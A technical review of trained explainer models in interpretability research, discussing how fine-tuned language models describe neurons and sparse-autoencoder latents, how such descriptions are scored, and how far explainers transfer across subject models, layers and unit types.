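# Generalization of trained explainer models across subject models, layers and unit types

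## Explainer models, the units they describe and the scores they get

An explainer is a language model fine-tuned to write short descriptions of units inside another language model, called the subject model. A unit is any small component whose activity researchers can measure. A description is a phrase, such as "names of capital cities", that identifies the text that makes the unit active. The explainer's backbone is the pretrained model that researchers fine-tuned to make it, which may be a copy of the subject model or a different model.

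Explainers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The field turned to automatic description because there are far too many units for people to inspect. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated interpretation, reports that a model's activations are usually decomposed into 16,384 to 262,144 units. Training an explainer also takes work, much of it spent gathering descriptions to train on. The better one explainer works on other units, layers and models, the less often somebody has to repeat that work.

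### Subject models and their units

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at each token position and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the numbers the model computes on a given text are its activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that often serves as a subject model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

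Inside each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated kinds of text, because the model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. A short phrase rarely describes everything that such a neuron fires on.

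Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find cleaner units. An SAE is a small separate network that takes an activation vector $h$ from one place in the subject model and rebuilds it from a few active ingredients:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, but training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero for any given token. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent. Each latent has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. An SAE's latents together form its dictionary. One public set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B has 32 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 131,000 per layer.

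A transcoder has the same two-step form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, again through a few active entries. Each transcoder feature therefore stands for a piece of what the MLP computes, while an SAE latent stands for a piece of what is present at one point in the model. A transcoder feature's decoder direction is the vector it contributes to the MLP's predicted output.

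Neurons are part of the subject model, but a dictionary's latents depend on how the dictionary was trained, so two dictionaries for the same layer can contain rather different units. A larger dictionary, for example, may split one concept among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. *DECODE* describes cases where the boundary between these latents is arbitrary.

### From exemplars to a description

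In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) traced one SAE latent through the whole procedure. They ran a 10-million-token text sample through the subject model and recorded where each latent was active. They then collected excerpts that activated this latent, such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". Such excerpts, with the active tokens marked, are the unit's exemplars. They gave 40 exemplars of 32 tokens each to a general-purpose language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, to find the common pattern. Its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and went on to mention returns and reversals. A second model was given only this description and new excerpts, including one about going back and one about frozen pizzas, and had to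 pick out those on which the latent was active.

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the most strongly activating excerpts were concise but missed much of the latent's weaker activity, while those based on a sample from all levels of activation were sometimes too broad to be useful.

The describing model in this procedure had no special training. A trained explainer replaces it with a model fine-tuned on thousands of pairs of a unit and an existing description. A text-reading explainer, such as the neuron explainer that Choi and colleagues released in 2024, still gets exemplars. A vector-reading explainer gets no text about the unit. Instead, researchers insert a vector that represents the unit, usually its decoder direction, into the explainer's activations, and the explainer continues a fixed prompt with a description.

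Most of the descriptions used to train the vector-reading explainers discussed here come from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels for millions of units. Another language model wrote those labels from exemplars. A trained explainer therefore learns to reproduce guesses of varying quality, and researchers usually test it against other guesses from the same source.

### Five kinds of transfer

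*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B to describe latents in its own layer 16, using 48,000 labeled latents from a dictionary of about 262,000. Saying that this explainer "generalizes" could mean five different things.

- It may describe latents of the same dictionary that were absent from its training data.
- It may describe latents of another dictionary on layer 16, for instance one with 65,000 latents that somebody trained separately.
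- It may describe latents from another layer of Gemma 3 27B, such as layer 31.
- It may describe another type of unit in the same model, such as MLP neurons or transcoder features.
- It may describe units of another subject model, such as the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

Meng and colleagues tested explainers on unseen latents, the second dictionary and two other subject models. They also report scores for layers 31, 40 and 53, but they trained a separate explainer for each of those layers. These scores are for native explainers, which are tested on the same subject model, layer and unit type they were trained on, so they do not measure transfer between layers. Papers often report results "across layers" in this sense, which is easy to misread as evidence of transfer.

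These tests also tend to change several things at once. A new subject model always comes with a new dictionary and new layers, and the labels may come from a different describing model as well. A drop in score alone is therefore not enough to tell which change caused it.

Two questions about subject models are often confused. One is whether a backbone A can learn to explain a different model B, given labeled units from B. The other is whether an explainer already trained to explain A works on B with no labels from B. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied the first question by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on labeled latents of Llama-3.1-8B. A good result there means that the explainer and its subject can be different models, but not that the explainer can do without training on the subject, since Qwen3-8B received the full set of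 Llama labels.

Meng and colleagues come much closer to the latter question. They kept their trained explainer fixed and trained only an adapter, a small linear map from the new subject model's activation space to the explainer's. Training the adapter required ordinary text but no descriptions of units. An explainer that reads vectors can hardly avoid needing something like this, because the coordinates of one model's vectors have no fixed meaning in another model, and the vectors may not even have the same length. For this reason, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built every explainer in *SAEExplainer* on the instruction-tuned version of its subject model. An explainer that reads text can process exemplars from any subject model unchanged, though its descriptions may not remain accurate.

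### Four ways to score a description

The oldest common measure is the simulator score, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons. A second language model, the simulator, receives the description and a text excerpt and predicts how active the unit is on each token. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ the prediction, the score is their Pearson correlation:

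$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means the prediction rises and falls exactly with the unit's activation, whatever the prediction's scale. For example, if a four-token excerpt has true activations 0, 0, 8, 0, the prediction 0, 0, 5, 0 scores 1. The prediction 0, 5, 0, 0, which is off by one token, scores −0.33. Researchers average the correlation over many excerpts and often multiply it by 100.

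Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the original study scored at least 0.8, and that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns. Paulo and colleagues object to the usual practice of relying heavily on excerpts where the unit is active. An SAE latent is inactive on more than 99.99% of text, so a useful description should above all distinguish the rare active cases from the rest.

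*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness in descriptions from the neuron explainer of Choi and colleagues. Many neurons with high simulator scores had low purity, which measures whether a unit activates strongly only on the concept in its description. Purity was lower among the 10% of neurons with the best simulator scores than in the whole sample. Puri and colleagues attribute the weakness to the explainer's training on descriptions selected for their simulator scores.

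Judge similarity takes less compute because it needs no activations. A language model grades how close the new description is to an existing reference label. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini with five grades from 0 to 1. To check the judge, they had one person compare 100 pairs of predictions. The person and the judge had the same preference in 64 pairs and opposite preferences in only 3. With partial credit for near misses, agreement was 81.25%.

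Reference agreement is the percentage of yes-or-no comparisons that the judge marks yes. In Meng and colleagues' version, the judge marks yes when two descriptions are synonymous, overlap strongly or have a strong direct association, or when one is a subset of the other. This rule is fairly lenient, so "animals" would match a reference about golden retrievers. A reference agreement of 50% is therefore not equivalent to an average judge similarity of 50, even though both scores run from 0 to 100.

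Generative accuracy tests a description without a reference label. A language model writes new texts from the description alone, and the researchers run them through the subject model to check whether the unit activates. He et al. give an example from Gemma 2 9B. The Neuronpedia label for one latent refers to coding syntax in web development, and a text written from that label produced an activation of 0. Their explainer's description named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.54, above the highest value in Neuronpedia's records for that latent. A vague description is hard to pass with, but an incomplete one can still score perfectly. If a unit fires on two unrelated topics, a description of only one of them can produce texts that activate it every time.

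### Retained performance and the choice of floor

A raw score after transfer is hard to interpret, since some units are harder to describe than others and some judges are more generous. A ratio helps. Let $T$ be the score of the transferred explainer, $N$ the score of a native explainer on the same test units, and $F$ a floor, the score of some method that has not learned the task. Retained performance is then

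$$R = \frac{T-F}{N-F}$$

A value of 1 means the transferred explainer matches the native one, and 0 means it does no better than the floor. The value may exceed 1 if the transferred explainer has a larger backbone than the native one, and may be negative if the explainer is badly misaligned.

The verdict depends heavily on $F$. Suppose, as an invented example, that a native explainer scores 75 and a transferred one 66.

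| Floor | Calculation | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 / 75 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 26 / 35 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 6 / 15 | 0.40 |

Depending on the floor, the same result looks like a near-complete success or like the loss of more than half of what training achieved. The two higher floors are realistic. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the native explainer had a judge similarity of 76.2. An untrained copy of the subject model reached 40.1 when they inserted the unit's vector and asked what it meant. A method that used no language model scored 58.5 by copying the label of the training latent whose direction was closest to the new latent's.

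The untrained-model floor shows what the backbone can do before it is trained on the task. The nearest-neighbor floor shows how well copying labels from similar units works, and so whether the explainer has learned more than a lookup. The nearest-neighbor floor is rather strict for transfer to a new subject model, because it uses labeled units from the setting under test, which a transferred explainer should make unnecessary.

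A floor can also be too low to be informative. In the study by Meng and colleagues, the untrained Gemma 3 27B had a reference agreement of between 1.2% and 2.5%, depending on the test set, so subtracting it hardly changes the ratio. Part of the gap above that floor may reflect only practice in writing short phrases that look like Neuronpedia labels. One remedy would be to shuffle the explainer's own descriptions among the units and score them again, since the shuffled descriptions would have the right style but no information about the unit.

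The ratio becomes unstable when the native explainer is poor. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 1B, one of the native explainers of Meng and colleagues agreed with the reference on 3.9% of the units in one test set. The denominator is then at most 3.9 points, so one point of noise in the transferred score changes retained performance by a quarter or more.

### How noisy the reference labels are

Judge similarity and reference agreement both depend on the reference label being right. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and sorted them by the source of the error.

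| Source of the zero score | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Poor reference label (ambiguous or wrong) | 43.5% |
| Plain error by the explainer | about 27% |
| Unit that almost never activates | 18% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |

In one case the latent fired on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but it scored zero because the reference label was about technical terms for computational processes. More than half of the zeros were due to the label or the judge. How to classify units that almost never activate is debatable. Li and colleagues class them as explainer errors but not as genuine ones, since a handful of examples may not be enough for anyone to describe such a unit.

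The analysis covers only the zero scores, so it doesn't show how often an explainer got full marks by repeating a wrong label. An explainer trained on labels from the same source could easily do this. There is some evidence that the explainer's descriptions are better overall than the reference labels, but the gap is small: the descriptions had a simulator score of 45.1, against 43.3 for the labels.

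Other checks of Neuronpedia labels found less favorable results. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random latents from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, the top exemplars had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct description. A study by He and colleagues measured the generative accuracy of the default labels in six combinations of subject model and layer and found values from 16% to 38%. Labels written for the same latents by stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better in eleven of twelve comparisons, so the low accuracy is partly due to the model that wrote the default labels rather than to the latents.

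Meng and colleagues responded by using a judge model to discard every latent with inconsistent exemplars or a vague label from both the training data and the test sets. This makes reference agreement more trustworthy, but it also restricts the result to latents that are easy to describe. The same judge model also did the final scoring.

Label noise harms comparisons between explainers less than these figures suggest. Suppose a share $q$ of the references is worthless and every method earns the same score $g$ on those units. Each measured score is then $(1-q)S + qg$, where $S$ is the score on the good references. The term $qg$ drops out of both differences in the formula for $R$ and the factor $(1-q)$ cancels, so retained performance is unchanged.

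The argument fails if the noise favors one explainer over the other. A native explainer is trained on the same set of labels that the references come from, so it picks up the labeling model's habits, such as frequent use of the phrase "technical terms related to". An explainer trained on another labeling model's output picks up different habits. It can score lower against these references even when its descriptions fit the units equally well, and retained performance then understates how well it transfers. Generative accuracy and the simulator score avoid this bias because they test a description against the unit's activations.

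## Explainers that read activating text

A text-reading explainer gets a unit's exemplars and no other information about the unit. It computes

$$d = g(E_\phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the unit, $E_\phi$ its set of exemplars and $d$ the description. The subject model affects $d$ only through $E_\phi$. If a neuron in one model and an SAE latent in another happened to have identical exemplars, the explainer would have no way to tell them apart.

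This is why such an explainer can take exemplars from any subject model. To collect them, researchers only need a number for each token, which they use to rank excerpts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define a feature in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* as any function from a model's representation to the real numbers. They developed their method for neurons at the research lab Transluce, but say it also applies to SAE latents and even to nonlinear features.

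The descriptions may still get worse, because the explainer was trained on one kind of exemplar set and other units may produce rather different ones.

### What can change in the exemplars

Researchers select and format exemplars in different ways. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in OpenAI's original neuron study. The team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL, then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation on any token, along with every token's activation as a number. Choi and colleagues gave their explainer 10 to 20 exemplars and put brackets around the strongly active tokens instead of printing numbers. Brackets led to better simulator scores than numbers for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had not been fine-tuned as an explainer. An explainer fine-tuned on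 one layout may do worse on another, but researchers can easily avoid this by reusing the training layout.

The text corpus is harder to hold constant. Choi and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million chatbot conversations, and 10 billion tokens of the web dataset FineWeb. If a unit responds to legal Latin or Fortran code and the corpus contains little of it, the unit's exemplars will show something else.

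van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter for general-purpose describing models. They targeted about 250 active SAE latents per experiment in each of two subject models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the procedure at a time. They then computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. Near 1, the same latents score well every time. Near 0, a latent's score in one run is almost no guide to its score in the next. For the simulator score they found:

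| What changed between runs | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.028 | 0.155 |
| Random draw of exemplars from one corpus | −0.021 | −0.049 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.568 | 0.435 |
| Wording of the description | 0.860 | 0.930 |

Changing the text changed the scores far more than changing the model that read it. Some of this instability probably comes from the scoring, since the descriptions remained similar by automatic measures. Averages were much steadier than individual scores. Across four corpora, the mean simulator score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. It is therefore safer for a transfer test to compare averages over hundreds of units than to compare particular units, though changing the corpus could still shift the average by more than many of the differences that such tests report.

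Tokenizers matter because the marks fall on tokens rather than words. One Llama neuron that Choi and colleagues describe responds to fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". A model with a different tokenizer may split those words elsewhere, which would make the bracketed pattern harder to recognize. Some tokens contain only part of a character and turn into nonsense when printed alone, which Choi and colleagues list as a problem for their marking scheme.

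Chat models also use special tokens to mark the start of a text or the end of a speaker's turn. Choi and colleagues put the same 30-token opening of a Llama chat before every web excerpt, so that the excerpt looked like a user's message. Other model families use different markers, and a model with no chat training has not been trained to use them.

Neurons can have negative activations too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activation of neuron $i$ is a product of two terms,

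$$\phi_i = \text{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z)\,(w_i^2 \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the vector entering the MLP, $w_i^1$ and $w_i^2$ are learned weights and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The second term can take either sign, so the product can as well. One neuron has its lowest activations on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and its highest on phrases such as "east coast". Choi and colleagues therefore collected two sets of exemplars for every neuron and wrote a description for each. SAE latents are usually zero or positive, so they have only one set.

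Units also differ in how specific they are. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method that uses several cooperating language-model agents, starts from the problem that a single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to be vague. An explainer trained on such neurons may learn to write phrases that cover a mixed set of exemplars but are too broad for a narrow unit. EleutherAI, an AI research group, discusses a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". All its exemplars contain "stop", but a description that mentions only that word would also cover many texts on which the feature is inactive.

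### MILAN and the neurons of image networks

The most varied tests of a trained explainer of this kind come from computer vision. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which describes neurons in image networks. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each masked to show only the regions where the neuron fired. These masked images are the visual counterpart of text excerpts with marked tokens.

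To train MILAN, the researchers collected exemplar sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks. They showed each set to three people, who wrote down what the visible regions had in common. MILAN consists of two models trained on these roughly 60,000 descriptions. An image-captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the exemplars $E$ with the phrase $d$, and a small language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability of the phrase for any neuron at all. MILAN generates 50 candidates with the captioning model and keeps the one with the highest value of

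$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The second term favors phrases that are unusual in general but likely for these exemplars, which counteracts the captioning model's tendency toward bland descriptions.

Hernandez and colleagues then trained MILAN on some networks and tested it on others. They compared its descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts from a language model's word representations. In the table below, the within-network column gives MILAN's scores on held-out neurons when its training data included the same networks, averaged here over the tested networks and weighted by number of units. The last column gives retained performance with a floor of zero, which is the transfer score divided by that average.

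| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer score | Within-network score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 | none reported | – |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on Places | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Networks trained on Places | Networks trained on ImageNet | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
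| Image classifiers | BigGAN, an image generator | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| BigGAN | Image classifiers | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

MILAN kept most of its score when it moved between AlexNet and ResNet152, two classifiers with quite different designs. It lost more on average when it moved between ImageNet, which consists mainly of pictures of objects, and Places, which consists mainly of pictures of scenes. One would expect this of an explainer whose only input is the exemplars, because changing the dataset changes what they show.

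The move from BigGAN to classifiers has the lowest score, so Hernandez and colleagues call it the hardest. But classifier neurons are harder to describe even for a MILAN trained on their own networks. Relative to that within-network baseline, the move from classifiers to BigGAN lost more, which suggests it was the harder of the two. The ratios to the baseline are rough, since the within-network tests used only a tenth of the neurons and a BERTScore of zero isn't a realistic floor.

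A separate test held out one network and trained MILAN on all the others:

| Held-out network | NetDissect | MILAN without this network | MILAN within network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

NetDissect, an older method that gives each neuron one label from a fixed list, is a more informative baseline than zero. MILAN beat it on all four held-out networks. MILAN also matched its own within-network score on two of them and fell clearly below it only on AlexNet trained on Places. These scores are also better than those from training on a single architecture, probably because the training data was more varied. However, there was also more training data, and it included another network with the same architecture as each held-out one.

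MILAN's mistakes fit the view that unfamiliar content is the main difficulty. It labeled one neuron that responds to a mix of animals, food and brass instruments "noodle dishes". It described a neuron that responds to sea life as "similar color patterns", and one that responds to crowds as "athletes", describing the context instead of the highlighted region. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate neuron descriptions, says MILAN's reliance on a hand-labeled dataset limits its use elsewhere. The captioning model was also not especially strong. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average BERTScore of 0.362 for MILAN on the same human descriptions, compared with 0.381 for ClipCap, a general captioning method retrained on this data.

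There is also some evidence that MILAN's descriptions of an unfamiliar network are accurate enough to act on. Hernandez and colleagues trained a new classifier, ResNet18, on images with the class name printed in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with misleading names, against 69.9% on images without them. They then searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "text" and "letter", and deleted 13 of the neurons they found. Accuracy on the misleading images rose by 4.9 percentage points, whereas choosing neurons without the descriptions gained less than one point. They used misleading images to decide when to stop deleting; without those images, the gain from using the descriptions was 3.1 points.

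### An explainer trained on Llama's neurons

Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to language models but replaced the human annotators with a language model and an automatic scorer. Their subject model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. They divided their corpus into three equal parts and took the explainer's exemplars from one, the exemplars for choosing between descriptions from another, and the final test exemplars from the third.

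For each neuron, they asked GPT-4o-mini for many candidate descriptions. To vary the candidates, they gave each prompt a different sample of 10 to 20 exemplars and one worked example from a pool of 19. The candidates could differ greatly in quality. For the neuron that responds to "ab", four of the five published candidates were vague or wrong (e.g. "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation") and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed the word fragments and scored 0.86.

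These are simulator scores on 25 new excerpts, 20 of them strongly activating and 5 random. A large general-purpose model would have been too slow to use as the simulator for every candidate, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead. This simulator takes a description and an excerpt and outputs a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token.

A good simulator should learn from accurate descriptions, but finding those requires a simulator. The researchers therefore trained in two rounds. They trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidate descriptions for about 2,100 neurons. They then used it to pick the best candidates for 2,000 other neurons and trained the final simulator on those.

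Transluce then trained the explainer by distillation, which means training one model on selected outputs of another. They generated 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 random neurons, kept the best one for each neuron, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write it directly from the exemplars. They used this explainer to generate 25 candidates for every neuron in the subject model and put the best one for each neuron in a public database. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database entries for 8,000 neurons. This second explainer scored slightly higher than the first, and its weights are the ones they released.

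For 100 random neurons, the researchers compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, who was one of the authors. The expert worked from the same pool of exemplars and could revise each description after seeing its simulator score. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 neurons. The explainer had some advantage because it made 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert made about three. The explainer tested was the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, not the released Llama model.

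The simulator had been trained on descriptions similar to the explainer's, so its scores might also have been biased in the explainer's favor. Choi and colleagues checked this by prompting Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without fine-tuning, to act as the simulator. The explainer kept a smaller lead, with the averages falling to 0.38 and 0.34 and the automatic description scoring higher for 65 neurons.

Much of the benefit of fine-tuning was that the explainer needed fewer attempts to find a high-scoring description. Choi and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o-mini's scores, which implies that the model without fine-tuning would need about 150 candidates per neuron to match the best of 50 from the fine-tuned version. The curves also suggest that the fine-tuned explainers would stay ahead with unlimited attempts. The explainer therefore learned, at least partly, which kinds of description score well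 for these neurons under this simulator. Whether that helps with other units has to be tested.

### How far the explainer has been tested

Every result above concerns neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test neurons were absent from the distillation data, but the training neurons were a random sample of the same population, so the tests show only transfer to unseen neurons from that population. The claim that the method works for SAE latents is plausible if it refers to the whole procedure, because researchers could repeat every step with latents in place of neurons. However, Choi and colleagues report no test of the finished explainer on latents or on another subject model.

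No later published work appears to test the 2024 explainer on SAE latents, transcoder features or another model's neurons either. Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer* page, which hosts the released weights, has an empty description, and the accompanying code, *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, is for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues, some of whom also work at Transluce, trained new explainers that read vectors for their work on SAE latents, and did not use the 2024 explainer as a baseline.

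Later work does use the neuron descriptions, but for the original subject model. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), for instance, uses them to classify which neurons are active when the model answers moral questions. The study did not check the individual descriptions on its moral prompts. The descriptions summarize each neuron's strongest activations on chat and web text, so a neuron may be active on a moral dilemma for some other reason. Choi and colleagues themselves found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

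Even on its original subject model, the trained explainer isn't clearly the best available. Puri and colleagues, who found the low purity mentioned earlier, also used a general-purpose model to describe neurons in layer 19. Text generated from these descriptions differed slightly less from ordinary text in the activations it produced than text generated from the trained explainer's descriptions. However, the new descriptions matched the neurons' activity in natural text considerably better. Part of that advantage may come from the corpus, because Puri and colleagues took both their exemplars and their test excerpts from the Pile, while Choi and colleagues based their descriptions on other text.

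An informative and fairly easy experiment would be to collect exemplars for SAE latents of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the original corpus, mark them in the original way and give them to the released explainer. The subject model, corpus and tokenizer would stay the same, so the type of unit would be the only major difference. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning would serve as the floor, and a copy fine-tuned on latents as the native explainer.

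### The simulator must transfer too

A low simulator score after a change of unit or model could mean that the description is bad or that the simulator can't use it. Choi and colleagues had this problem within their own subject model. Some neurons respond to special tokens, so accurate descriptions have to name those tokens. But the simulator used the same tokenizer as the subject model, and it couldn't score descriptions that contained them. They added four new tokens to the vocabulary as stand-ins for Llama's markers for the start of a text, the start and end of a speaker label, and the end of a turn. They also added 109 neurons whose candidate descriptions mentioned special tokens to the first simulator's training data. A subject model with different markers would need a similar fix.

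Li and colleagues trained a new simulator for SAE latents instead of reusing the one for neurons. They followed the same training method but used SAE labels from Neuronpedia and exemplars from FineWeb. Transluce lists the new simulator separately from the one it released in 2024, and the model card describes it as a scorer for features in Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues don't report how the old simulator performs on latents, so retraining may have been necessary or only a precaution. The subject model also changed slightly, from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to the base version.

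Scores from different simulators are therefore not on a common scale. The same automatic descriptions of the same 100 neurons scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another. The difference between the 0.61 of Choi and colleagues and the 45.1 out of 100 that Li and colleagues report for SAE latents does not show that latents are harder to describe. A fair comparison needs one simulator for both explainers on the same units, and preferably a second simulator trained on neither explainer's style of description.

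A retrained simulator still favors broad descriptions. In EleutherAI's example, a feature is active on "stop" only when the word appears with "don't" or "won't". A simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation, because most test excerpts come from texts where the feature is active. Choi and colleagues included five random excerpts in each test set to penalize broad descriptions, but a random excerpt seldom contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't". Excerpts chosen to include such uses would expose the error.

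## Explainers that read a vector

A vector-reading explainer receives a unit's vector instead of its exemplars, so the choice of corpus and exemplars can affect its descriptions only through the training labels.

### From a direction to a phrase

Later layers of a transformer read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If the vector at one token position has a large component in a direction that represents coffee, later layers can use it to predict words about coffee. Researchers use the same mechanism to insert a vector, by adding a latent's decoder direction at one or more positions of the prompt and letting the remaining layers run as usual. Attention then carries the information to the position where the model predicts the next word. An explainer that Meng and colleagues trained described one such direction as "coffee and its contexts".

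For a unit with vector $v$ and a reference label with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log p(y_k \mid \text{prompt}, v, y_{<k})$$

The sum runs over only the label's tokens. The prompt is nearly the same for every unit, so once the explainer has learned the general style of the labels, it can lower the loss further only by using information in $v$.

The labels do not quite match the vectors. A label describes the text that activates a latent, which depends on the SAE's encoder weights rather than on the decoder direction. The label and the direction usually concern the same concept, since otherwise this training would not work. But the direction does not contain the latent's activation threshold, so the explainer has to infer from the direction alone how narrow the latent is.

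Models can do some of this without training. SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) inserts an activation into a model's prompt and asks the model what the activation means. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to latents of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They asked the model for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the residual stream at "X", in an early layer, with a scaled decoder direction.

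The model gave contradictory explanations when the scale was too low and generic ones, such as a definition of what a word is, when it was too high. The best scale also varied between latents, so Kharlapenko and colleagues generated explanations at 32 scales from 0 to 200. They ranked them using the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the model's activation at the end of the prompt, which indicates whether the model picked up the latent. They also used the entropy of the first answer token, which rises when the model loses the latent's meaning. Given the three highest-ranked explanations, a judge model found agreement with the Neuronpedia label for about 54% of latents.

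They then checked 100 disagreements by hand. Under a strict standard, the untrained model's explanation alone was correct in 20 cases and the label alone in 21. Under a more forgiving standard, the counts were 33 and 9. The standards differ mainly in whether a word's meaning counts as a description of a latent that responds to the word itself. The labels were also weak, since GPT-3.5 had written them from a few exemplars.

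The untrained method had particular trouble with latents that respond to spelling. For a latent active on words beginning with "Char", it produced explanations about gifts (from "charity") and charming things. Training on labels seems to help here. Meng and colleagues' explainer described a latent for words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "Gucci", as "gu- prefix".

### Three ways to insert the vector

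Li and colleagues put the vector in place of a token's embedding, before the first layer, and ask the explainer an ordinary question about it, such as what it means at layer 12. One explainer handles latents from every layer for which they had labels. They trained it either by updating all its weights or with LoRA, which learns a small low-rank change to the weights. The two versions had almost the same judge similarity, 76.2 and 76.0.

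Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer free-form questions about activations. Their prompt contains a placeholder token for each vector. After the second layer, they add the vector $v$ to the explainer's own activation $h_p$ at the placeholder's position $p$:

$$h'_p = h_p + \lVert h_p\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The bars denote a vector's length. Since $v/\lVert v\rVert$ has length 1, the added vector is always as long as $h_p$, whatever the length of $v$. The same explainer can therefore accept vectors from different sources without a separately tuned scale for each. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to $h_p$ instead of replacing $h_p$ because replacement made activations grow excessively during training. *SAEExplainer* (He et al.) adopts the same formula and insertion layer, with one placeholder for the latent.

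Meng and colleagues insert the vector at the layer it came from. A latent of a layer-16 SAE enters the explainer after layer 16, at $S$ positions near the end of the prompt:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad s = 1,\dots,S$$

- $h_s$ is the explainer's activation at position $s$ before the insertion, and $h'_s$ the activation after it.
- $S$ is 4 by default, covering the last four tokens of the prompt, which belong to the formatting that opens the model's reply.
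- $v$ is the decoder direction, and dividing by its length $\lVert v\rVert$ leaves only the direction.
- $\bar n$ is the average length of $h_1,\dots,h_S$, which puts the insertion on the same scale as the explainer's activations.
- $\alpha$ is the strength of the insertion, 0.2 by default.

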